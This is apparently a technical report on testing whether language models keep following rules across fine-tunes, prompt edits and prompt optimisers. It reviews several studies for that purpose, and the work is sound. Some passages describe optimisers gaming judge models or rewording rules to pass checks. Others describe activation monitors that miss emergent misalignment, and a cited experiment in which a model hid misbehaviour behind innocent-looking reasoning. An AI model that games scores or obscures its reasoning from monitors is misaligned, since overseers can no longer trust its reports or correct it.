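| Model and suite | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
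| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, citations | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Llama 3, total of 90 | 39 | 39 | 44 | 68 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, citations | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Qwen 2.5, total of 90 | 50 | 48 | 48 | 65 | 69 |

Prompt C clearly reallocated Qwen's passes. Extraction gained 18 cases and citations lost 17, while the total fell only from 50 to 48. Prompt D would be easier to adopt by mistake, because a developer who looked only at Qwen's total would see a gain of 15 cases and miss the loss of 10 of the 26 citation passes.

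The same generic rules that hurt Qwen's citations came with a small gain for Llama 3, from 19 to 22, so a prompt edit that is safe for one model may not be for another. Prompt E explicitly protected the source-only requirement, but citation passes still fell by five for Qwen and three for Llama 3, so telling a model to keep following the other rules evidently isn't a reliable safeguard.

#### What went wrong in the failed cases

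Under the baseline prompt, most extraction failures came from code fences, added explanations or malformed JSON. Prompts D and E stated the output format more forcefully, which accounts for much of the improvement under them. Commey therefore treats the extraction result as evidence that a minimal prompt is inadequate for strict JSON, not that the improved prompts are better in general.

In the citation suite, models left out citation markers or expected terms, or didn't give the required answer when the sources were insufficient. In the instruction suite, they got counts wrong, missed required patterns or failed to refuse clearly. The citation checks test only for markers and words, so a response that cites the wrong source could pass, and a well-supported answer in different words could fail.

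#### How far to trust the counts

The extraction suite started with 20 hand-written cases and the other two with 15 each. Commey brought each suite up to 30 with variants generated from templates. Cases built from the same template probably pass or fail together, so the 30 cases in a suite carry less information than 30 independent ones would.

Qwen's loss on citations under prompt C is large enough to remain significant despite some of these problems. Commey reports only totals, not how individual cases changed, but a fall from 26 to 9 means at least 17 losses and at most 4 gains. McNemar's test then gives a $p$-value of at most 0.0009, which is below even the Bonferroni threshold of 0.002 for the 24 comparisons with the baseline. If the suite were worth only 15 independent cases, the worst-case value would be about 0.04, which is above that threshold. Llama 3's fall from 19 to 16 would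 not be significant under any combination of losses and gains.

An earlier run on the 20 hand-written extraction cases is another reason for caution. In that run, Llama 3 passed all 20 with the baseline prompt and 90% with the improved one, the opposite direction from the main experiment. The 30-case suite begins with the same hand-written cases, but the baseline now passes none of them, which suggests that the prompts, checks or software changed between the runs.

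The design also doesn't show why citations suffered. Prompts C and D differ in both content and position, and each adds several instructions at once. To find the harmful instruction, Commey would have to add them one at a time in the same position.

### When following a rule makes the answer worse

A revised prompt can also get a model to follow the new rule but make the rest of its reply worse. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked models 40 ordinary questions, such as how to write a research paper, with and without one added restriction. The restrictions banned commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or connecting words such as "however". Two more combined the comma ban with another ban. A judge model saw the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side and rated how comprehensive each was from 1 to 10.

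The average loss across all eight restrictions ranged from 14% for Mistral-7B-Instruct with one judge to 48% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with another. GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, lost 31%. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to avoid commas, its average answer shrank from 685 tokens to 297. Llama obeyed most of the eight restrictions in 92 to 100% of responses, so measuring adherence alone would have revealed almost no problem.

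The restriction relevant to the retailer is the ban on bullet points and other lists, which lowered Llama's performance by 12.9%. The retailer's ban on "guarantee" is probably less harmful than a ban on "the", because "guarantee" is a much rarer word. Shorter answers may also suit a shop that wants 80 words.

The measured loss also depends on whether the judge scores answers separately or compares them side by side. When the judge scored Llama's answers one at a time on informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, the average loss was 3.5%, compared with 23.4% side by side. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that separate scoring misses most of the damage. But judge models often give longer answers higher scores, a bias Commey also warns about, and side-by-side comparison may exaggerate this bias. The true loss to a reader could therefore lie between the two figures.

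#### Writing first and applying the rule second

The researchers tested whether the models could write a full answer under a restriction by letting them answer freely and then rewrite the answer to obey it. This test used 10 questions and two restrictions, no commas and no "the". The table gives the final answer's length as a share of the unrestricted answer's length. It also compares the instruction-tuned models with their base models on all eight restrictions.

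| Model | Length, one pass (%) | Length, two passes (%) | Change in comprehensiveness, base model (%) | Change in comprehensiveness, instruction-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 96 | −7.5 | −25.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13 | 59 | +7.1 | −48.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 52 | 91 | −11.2 | −17.4 |

Llama and Mistral recovered nearly all the lost length, so the restriction didn't force them to be brief. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call this a planning failure, in which the model reads the restriction and commits to an unnecessarily short answer. But the rewriting prompt also told the models to stay comprehensive, and the one-pass prompt didn't. Adding that request to the one-pass prompt would show how much of the recovery came from working in two steps. Qwen recovered less, and some of its rewrites without commas contained four words or fewer.

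The base models lost much less, and the Qwen base model even improved. The researchers infer that instruction tuning ties good answers to a few familiar layouts, which a restriction disrupts. This explanation fits the Qwen results well but the Mistral results only weakly, because Mistral's base model lost almost two thirds as much as the tuned one. Base models also tend to give messy, repetitive answers, which have less room to get worse, and a base model that ignored the restriction would show no loss.

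The researchers also predicted the length of an answer from the model's internal state before it wrote the first word. The prediction explained 51 to 93% of the variance in length in the tuned models and none in the two base models tested. This isn't direct evidence of a plan, because the prompts with a restriction contained different text and led to much shorter answers. Detecting the restriction would be enough to predict much of the variation in length, and the prediction would work best where the restriction shortened answers most. Predicting length among answers given under the same restriction would be a better test.

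#### SustainScore

Prompt edits can make correct answers wrong as well as short. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measure this with a metric called SustainScore:

1. Give the model a set of tasks and keep only those it solves.
2. Extract five constraints from each successful answer, one each on length, keywords, method, style and structure. For instance, if the answer used a system of equations, the constraint may require one.
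3. Add the constraints to the task, run the model again and record how many tasks it still solves.

The constraints can't make the task impossible because the model's first answer already met them. A manual check of 200 constraints found that 97.5% matched the original answer. The table gives the percentage of solved tasks that models solved again. The multi-hop questions require facts from several documents.

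| Model | Mathematics | Multi-hop questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.5 | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.2 | 69.8 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.3 | 73.9 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 |

SustainScore is the same ratio as backward trust compatibility, $a/(a+b)$. It leaves out tasks the model failed at first but would solve with the constraints, so a score of 86.5 doesn't mean accuracy fell by 13.5%. Any change to the prompt will cause some losses by this measure.

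As a control, Qi and colleagues paraphrased mathematics problems to the same length as the constrained versions without adding any constraint. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 92.7% of the problems it had solved before, so rewording alone explains 7.3 of the 13.5 points it lost on the constrained versions. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, rewording explains 6.8 of 9.7 points. This is more than half of the loss for both models, although Qi and colleagues call the effect of rewording negligible. They report this control only for mathematics, where the losses were smallest, so the larger drops in programming may be due more to the constraints.

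Moving the constraints in front of the problem had no consistent effect. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by 6 points, raised another model's by 3.5 and changed the other four by 2 points or less. Telling the model to put the correct solution first and the constraints second didn't remove the loss either.

Qi and colleagues raised the number of required keywords from 1 to 16, with no other constraints. The models included over 94% of the keywords on average but solved only about 84% of the problems they had solved before, and most of the decline came with the first five keywords. When constraints were applied one type at a time, length and keyword constraints lowered scores the most, to an average of about 77%, compared with 85% for structure. Most of the retailer's rules concern length or keywords, so it should check that refunds are still correct whenever it adds a rule.

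### Prompts that a program rewrites

So far, people have written the edits. A prompt optimiser automates the process. It tries a prompt on sample tasks, has a language model suggest revisions, and keeps the prompt with the best score. In the notation above, it seeks

$$\max_s \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid s, x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

This is the reinforcement learning objective, but with the prompt $s$ as the variable and the weights $\theta$ fixed. A rule that $r$ doesn't score is no better protected here than in training. The optimiser may delete it, weaken it, or leave it in place and add text that makes the model ignore it.

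Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats prompt optimisation, weight training and picking the best of several outputs as three ways to exploit the same flaws in a score. One production system used a judge model to rate the reasons given for reported defects. A rewritten prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge model favoured, but the system was no more precise at finding defects. In a separate incident, correct compliance rules were removed because of faulty labels. Wahi reports both cases briefly and ran no new experiments on language models, so the cases show that such failures can happen but not how often.

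An owner can read a prompt and restore the old one, which is much easier than inspecting weights, but can't tell from reading it how the model will respond. Capping the number of edited words is a poor substitute for a KL penalty, because one short line can change behaviour more than a long addition.

#### A preregistered test of unscored rules

Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested three optimisers. GEPA has a language model reflect on transcripts of earlier attempts, MIPROv2 uses a statistical model to choose among proposed instructions, and TextGrad turns written criticism into prompt revisions. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and analysis before the main runs.

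The main evidence comes from HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions. The initial prompt required the model to output only a single JSON object, cite paragraphs from the supplied text, answer "UNANSWERABLE" when the text was insufficient, and keep the answer within 20 words. The optimisers' only feedback was whether the answer was correct. Responses were limited to 200 tokens, and a response without a readable JSON object counted as breaking every rule about its content.

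By the planned analysis, all three optimisers damaged rule-following. Han and Kim then looked at the failures and found that the optimised prompts had led the model to reason aloud before the JSON. Many responses reached the 200-token limit before the JSON appeared. They ran the same prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

| Measure | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
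| Correct, 200-token limit (%) | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| Correct, 1,024-token limit (%) | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| No readable JSON, 200-token limit (%) | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| No readable JSON, 1,024-token limit (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Net increase in citation failures, 200-token limit (points) | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| Net increase in citation failures, 1,024-token limit (points) | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
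| Reasoning before the JSON, 1,024-token limit (%) | 2.7 | 38.9 | 62.2 | 25.7 |

When responses were allowed to be longer, citations were slightly more reliable under the revised prompts than under the initial prompt. Of the 1,110 new citation failures at the lower limit, 1,092 were responses without readable JSON. The optimisers therefore caused one problem, reasoning before the JSON, which the checks counted several times.

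That one problem is still a broken rule, and software that expects only JSON would reject every response that opens with reasoning. The score didn't reflect this because it was based on the first JSON object in each response. The optimisers had mostly kept the rules, with the key phrase surviving in 61 of 63 cases, so comparing the old and new prompts for missing lines would have caught very little.

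Han and Kim tried the obvious fix, repeating the optimisation with a score of zero for any output that broke a rule. On HotpotQA, GEPA's share of strictly valid JSON rose from 19.2% to 73.7%, while correct answers fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. With TextGrad, validity also rose, but correct answers fell by 14 points. MIPROv2 returned the initial prompt, which had started with a score near zero because over 90% of its outputs broke the JSON rule, mostly with code fences.

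Each optimiser tried at most ten prompts per run, so longer searches could find other shortcuts. Han and Kim used Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model, and did not run their planned repeat with an open-weight one. They found no substantial damage on the other two benchmarks, SQuAD 2.0 and IFEval. The study therefore gives little support to the broad claim that optimisers weaken unscored rules, but its narrower finding about format is convincing for this model and task.

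#### Prompts that change the rule

A prompt optimiser may reword a rule even when compliance with that rule is scored. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, optimised 148 IFEval prompts that GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 attempts. In one prompt, the optimiser TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65", and in another it banned words that the original allowed. A 65-sentence response satisfies both versions of the first rule, so that change improves the pass rate but restricts the model more than the user asked.

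A judge model flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for this kind of manipulation and 37% of those from PrefPO, the researchers' own method. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so the absolute rates are unreliable. A safety margin can sometimes be useful. If asking for 60 words kept replies under 80 more reliably, the retailer might prefer that wording, provided the answers remained complete.

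#### Choosing the winner by luck

An optimiser can also pick a prompt that isn't better. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) chose its best candidate on 24 validation tasks and notes that this inflates the winner's score. Suppose ten prompts each have a true pass rate of 50%. On 24 tasks, each measured rate has a standard error of about 10 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 66% on average through luck alone. The effect is smaller in practice because all the candidates face the same tasks, but the retailer still needs fresh test prompts to find out whether the winner improved anything.

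### Training with one template and running with another

SFT trains a model on example responses to customer messages, which are formatted with a prompt template the owner chose. If the owner later serves the model with a different template, the model receives prompts in a format that training didn't cover. The new behaviour may carry over completely, partly or not at all.

*CrisisSense-LLM* (2024) fine-tuned models to classify social media posts about disasters, using four types of template, and then ran the best five checkpoints with a fifth type. Although the weights were unchanged, the responses no longer followed the required format, and in the worst case accuracy fell by more than half. Part of the fall may reflect answers that the scoring could not match to a label, so it doesn't show that the models had lost the ability to classify posts.

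The retailer could make this mistake without noticing if it trains its adapter on plain question-and-answer pairs, then serves it through software that adds the chat template and a system prompt. If the closing line disappears, the adapter may look faulty when the cause is the change in format. The retailer could check by running the same adapter with both formats.

Sadrieh found that training on several phrasings mainly raised average accuracy and didn't reliably make results on individual examples steadier. This may be partly because the phrasings interfere with one another. For 57% of the trained weights, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the total update. Two methods that resolve these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variation per example in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. Sadrieh measured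 answers to tasks and didn't test whether models trained with these methods would still obey a rule such as an 80-word limit after the prompt changed.

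## How to monitor rule-following across releases

A fine-tune, a prompt edit or a new template can break a rule that nobody meant to change, so the retailer should test its rules before every release. It can do this in six steps:

1. List the rules and what it costs to break each one. A 90-word reply is a nuisance, but a reply that uses "guarantee" might commit the retailer to something it can't deliver. The list should also cover habits that the system prompt doesn't mention, such as greeting customers by name, since Yang and colleagues found that large regressions were more common among unstated requirements.
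2. Build a frozen test suite (a fixed set of prompts and checks) with enough cases for each rule. Some cases should make the rule hard to follow. For example, a customer who asks "Do you guarantee delivery by Friday?" invites the model to repeat the word.
3. Record the weights, any adapter, the system prompt, the chat template and the decoding settings, including the temperature, the token limit and whether the model reasons before it answers.
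4. Run the old and new versions on the same items. Include version 0 as well, because small changes can add up over several releases.
5. For each rule, report how many cases the change helped and how many it hurt, and apply the paired test.
6. Accept or block the release, using criteria that the retailer chose before it saw the results.

Both versions should run on the same server in the same session. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. That difference is as large as many of the effects the retailer would be looking for.

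### Deciding whether a loss is small enough

Finding no significant loss isn't a good enough reason to accept a release, because a small suite can miss a large loss. The retailer can instead decide how large a loss it would tolerate and check whether the data rule out anything worse. If the change hurts $b$ of $N$ cases and helps $c$, the standard error of the net change is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/N\,}}{N}.$$

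Suppose a change hurts 12 of 300 cases and helps 9. The net change is −1 point, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and the 90% confidence interval runs from −3.5 to +1.5. A retailer that tolerates a 5-point loss on the word limit can accept this release, but one that tolerates only a 3-point loss needs more cases. Kaplan reports null results similarly, as the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval (here ±3.5 points).

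As a rough guide, Commey suggests 400 to 600 cases per version to detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time. That range is about right for a model that passes well over 90% of its cases. Detecting a drop from 75% to 70% would take about 1,250 cases per version if each version were tested on different cases. If both versions run on the same cases, about 310 are enough when 10% of the results change between pass and fail, or 625 when 20% do.

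### Rules that must not fail

Some rules need a limit on the failure rate itself, however the old version performed. If a model breaks a rule with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 independent runs produce no failures, the retailer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. That may still be too high, because at 2,000 conversations a day, a 1% failure rate means 20 failures. The table shows how many runs it takes to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence.

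| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The retailer has to fix the number of runs in advance. If it adds runs after each failure until the total fits the table, it no longer has 95% confidence. A strict test also blocks some good versions. A model that breaks the rule once in 1,000 replies completes 300 runs without a failure only 74% of the time.

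The runs also have to be independent. At temperature 0, running one prompt 300 times is close to running it once. Results for different wordings of the same question also tend to agree. In Kaplan's data, this correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If it tripled the variance here, 300 runs would give about as much information as 100 independent runs, and the limit would be about 3%. Even with independent runs, the limit applies to real conversations only if the test prompts resemble them.

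The retailer doesn't have to rely on the model alone to follow a rule that code can check. Its software can add the closing line and regenerate any reply that contains "guarantee".

### Repeated runs and held-out cases

A model that samples its replies can follow a rule on one attempt at a prompt and break it on the next. If it follows the rule half the time, two runs of the same version will give different results on that prompt half the time. The retailer should therefore run the old version twice and count the cases that flip between pass and fail. If 6% flip between those runs and 7% flip between the old and new versions, the update has probably changed little. The tests should use the same temperature as the live service, because testing at temperature 0 can miss failures that occur only in some samples.

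Running each prompt several times helps identify which prompts a change affected. A fall from five passes in five to one in five is much better evidence than a single run changing from pass to fail. But for estimating how often the model follows a rule overall, the same number of runs gives a more precise result when spread over more prompts. Suppose a model always follows a rule on 80% of prompts and follows it half the time on the rest. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of its average is 0.9 points if every run uses a different prompt, and 2.1 points if 100 prompts are run ten times each.

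The retailer also needs two sets of test cases. Staff can use a development set as often as they like while they revise prompts or choose checkpoints. They decide whether to release using a held-out set, which nobody tunes against. If someone rewrites the prompt to fix failures in the held-out set, those cases become development cases and the retailer has to replace them.

Even a held-out test becomes less reliable when a team uses it repeatedly. A version that breaks a rule in 1% of replies has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If a team submits ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To lower that chance to 5%, the team would need to require about 530 runs without a failure from each version.

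### Testing weights and prompt separately

When a release changes both the weights and the prompt, the retailer can test all four combinations. Suppose it runs each of them on the same 200 prompts and counts how often the closing line appears:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 96% | 93% |
| New weights | 94% | 71% |

On its own, the new prompt lowers adherence by 3 points and the new weights lower it by 2. If the effects simply added up, the new release would score 91%, but it scores 71%. The difference is the interaction,

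$$71 - 94 - 93 + 96 = -20 \text{ points}.$$

The estimate has a standard error of about 4 points if we treat the four scores as separate samples, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the loss occurs only when the new weights and the new prompt are used together.

Testing one change at a time would have been misleading here, because whichever change came second would have seemed to cause nearly all of the drop. If the retailer had changed the prompt first, the prompt would have seemed to lower the score by 3 points and the weights by 22. In the opposite order, the weights would have seemed to lower it by 2 points and the prompt by 23.

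The same table shows that restoring the old prompt would bring adherence to 94%, and restoring the old weights would bring it to 93%. The retailer can therefore keep whichever change it values more.

The weights of versions 0, 1 and 3 and the two system prompts give six combinations to test. Measuring the effect of reinforcement learning without the staff-answer adapter would take another training run, because version 3 began from weights that already included the adapter. If the reinforcement learning used the revised prompt, version 3 may do worse with the original prompt simply because it wasn't trained with it.

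### Commey's evaluation suite and staged releases

Commey's Minimum Viable Evaluation Suite specifies what a team should keep so that others can check its release decisions. The core version requires a test set that deliberately covers different kinds of cases, explicit pass criteria, the versions of the prompt and model, and a sample of human-reviewed results. Each type of failure needs a test that detects it and evidence that the test works. Systems that retrieve documents or use tools have further requirements, such as separate scores for retrieval or for each tool.

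The checklist is sensible, but there is little evidence yet that it prevents regressions. Commey's experiment with five prompts shows why one total score isn't enough, but it doesn't compare teams that use the suite with teams that don't. Commey suggests at least 100 examples for an early system, slightly more than the 90 in the experiment. The applications Commey describes are composite scenarios, so they aren't evidence from real deployments either.

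Commey also recommends keeping prompts under version control, recording a reason for every change, and releasing a new prompt to only 5 to 10% of traffic at first. The team watches it for 24 to 48 hours and rolls it back if pass rates or user satisfaction fall. This trial is better at catching a broken template than a rare violation. For a retailer with 2,000 conversations a day, 5% of traffic over two days is 200 conversations. A rule that the model breaks in 1% of replies would produce no failures 13% of the time, and one or two failures might not attract attention.

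An owner of open weights can easily roll back a release if it has saved the weights, prompt and template together. Restoring only the old prompt pairs it with the new weights, a combination that may never have been in service. The retailer can use the two-by-two test to check how well that combination works before it has to rely on it.

### Choosing which tests to run after a change

Running every test after every change becomes expensive when each test is a long task. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, propose dividing the tests into groups, which they call slices, and running a few tests from each slice to find the ones most likely to have regressed. The method works as follows:

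1. Run the old version on every test, and extract ten measures of how it worked from its logs, such as the share of steps it spent on testing.
2. Use an evolutionary search to form slices of tests with similar measures, in which nearly all tests pass or nearly all fail.
3. After a change, run one to four tests from each slice, and rank the slices by how much their failures and their measures changed.

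Muse and colleagues tried this on an agent that fixes software bugs, using the 500 issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The first prompt change mainly revised the instructions for submitting a solution, and the second let the agent issue commands through tool calls instead of formatted text.

| Change | Issues solved before (%) | Issues solved after (%) | Slices that regressed |
|---|---|---|---|
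| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4 | 63.4 | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4 | 76.8 | 7 of 52 |
| First prompt change | 56.4 | 50.6 | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8 | 62.4 | 12 of 60 |

Three of the four changes raised the total, but all three also made some slices worse, even the second prompt change (which raised the total by 24.6 points). However, one extra failure is enough for a slice to count as regressed, and slices contain only 5 to 19 issues. A slice in which every issue passed before can only stay the same or get worse. Some slices would probably regress even if the unchanged agent were rerun, and such a rerun would show how many regressions to expect by chance.

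On average, 97 to 98% of the issues in a slice had the same result under the old version, compared with 74 to 84% for two standard clustering methods. The search used those same results to form the slices, which makes the high agreement less impressive. Muse and colleagues also report that CASPER ranked regressed slices better than a random order, which is a weak baseline.

The retailer has little need for CASPER. Its tests are short replies, so running all of them takes little compute. It can also group the tests by rule, and those groups are easier to interpret than slices found by a search. CASPER makes more sense for agents whose tests take many steps, if the owner has their logs and the results of earlier changes to train the ranking.

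### Calibrating a test with known doses

A result of "no change" means little unless the retailer knows how large a change its suite can detect. To investigate this, Kaplan caused changes of known strength by training LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share with subtly harmful answers from 0 to 100%.

Kaplan's questions measure dispositions rather than adherence to explicit constraints. They test whether a model declines more resources or access than its task needs (which Kaplan calls self-interest), whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and whether it refuses harmful requests. The method would work equally well for testing whether a model follows a word limit, but the results don't show how fine-tuning affects that.

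To measure noise, Kaplan ran every version twice. On self-interest, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, as we'd expect by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the tested models and only 2 to 16% from the model that scored the answers, so adding questions would reduce it more than improving the scorer. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama.

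The table gives the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

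The 75% version of Qwen looked unchanged with reasoning on, but it gave an aligned answer 30 points less often with reasoning off. Senthil Kumar's results show that reasoning also affects which explicit rules a model follows, so the retailer should test every reasoning setting it might use.

Kaplan also concludes, from a small preliminary run with 47 questions about seven dispositions, that a single overall score would not have shown the change. After training on harmful advice alone, Qwen's overall score changed by −2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. Self-interest fell by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the latter was borderline. If two of seven equally weighted scores fall by 17 points and the rest hold steady, the average falls by about 5, which is inside that interval. So the overall score may well have fallen, but the run was too small to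 detect it. The fall in self-interest is better supported, because self-interest also fell by 12 points in a later run with new questions.

Even training on correct advice lowered refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 in Qwen with reasoning off, although Kaplan had not planned these comparisons. Comparing a model fine-tuned on harmful answers with the original model would therefore have mixed the effect of those answers with that of fine-tuning itself.

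The retailer could calibrate its suite by training adapters on different versions of the staff answers, with the closing line missing from 0%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the answers. The smallest share that produces a detectable drop would show roughly how many flawed answers a training set must contain before the problem can be detected with the suite.

### Monitoring the model's internal state during training

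The tests so far require a version that is ready to answer questions. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) instead read a model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. They looked for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated conversations.

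For each of seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, they gave the original model system prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. The difference between the average activations gives a direction $\mathbf{d}_t$ for trait $t$. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ had moved along each direction since the start:

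$$\Delta s_t = (\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{now}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{start}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_t .$$

A statistical model then used the seven changes to predict the share of misaligned answers, and flagged the checkpoint if the prediction exceeded 6%. On 468 checkpoints from held-out datasets, the monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous ones (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). These checkpoints came from only 36 training runs, so they are far from independent. The 95% interval for the miss rate, which accounts for this, is 0.4% to 3.6%.

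Error rates were much higher when the conditions changed. For models trained on all their weights instead of with LoRA, the monitor missed about 21.5% of dangerous checkpoints. A monitor calibrated on smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14B Qwen model, and still missed 16.4% after recalibration on that model. Monitoring also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. Early warning was rare even under the original conditions. Of 24 dangerous runs, four triggered the alarm before misaligned answers crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four later.

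Kaplan used the same code and found another difficulty. Training on correct medical advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading, although the model's behaviour on self-interest had not become less aligned, and harmful answers then added only about half as much to the shift. But when Nghiem and colleagues trained models on matched harmless and dangerous advice about extreme sports, their full monitor missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe ones. A single reading is evidently less reliable than the pattern across all seven readings.

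These error rates don't apply to explicit constraints. The retailer could look for a direction that distinguishes short replies from long ones, but counting the words in a few hundred replies from each checkpoint would be simpler and would measure compliance directly.

### How a monitor becomes less reliable

Checking rules such as "be courteous" requires a judge model, and judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations but also flags 2% of good replies. If 1% of replies break the rule, the judge flags 2.9%, and about two thirds of those flags are wrong. It would flag even a perfect model about six times in 300 runs, so people need to review each flag if the test allows no failures. Judges also miss violations. Kaplan's classifier recognised only 77% of known harmful medical answers. With a judge like that, 300 runs without a flag would put the upper limit on the true violation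 rate at about 1.3% instead of 1%.

Scoring the old and new versions with the same judge cancels out the judge's biases, as Kaplan argues, but only if those biases affect both versions equally. Judges tend to favour longer responses, so an update that lengthens replies may raise their courtesy score even if nothing else has changed. A hosted judge can also change between releases, so the retailer should freeze the judge's version as well as its own.

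A frozen suite becomes less representative as customers ask about new products and policies. Commey recommends adding cases based on failures in real use and recording where each case came from. New totals then can't be compared with old ones, but an owner of open weights can run the old versions on the new cases. The owner also has to keep test cases out of the training data, which is easy to overlook if both come from the same customer conversations.

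The suite also becomes less useful when a team optimises for it, because once a strict checker is part of the reward, a high score from it is weaker evidence that the replies are good. Kaplan cites an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model during training whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model continued to misbehave but wrote reasoning that looked innocent. The retailer should therefore keep at least one check out of training and prompt optimisation, such as having staff read a random sample of complete conversations.
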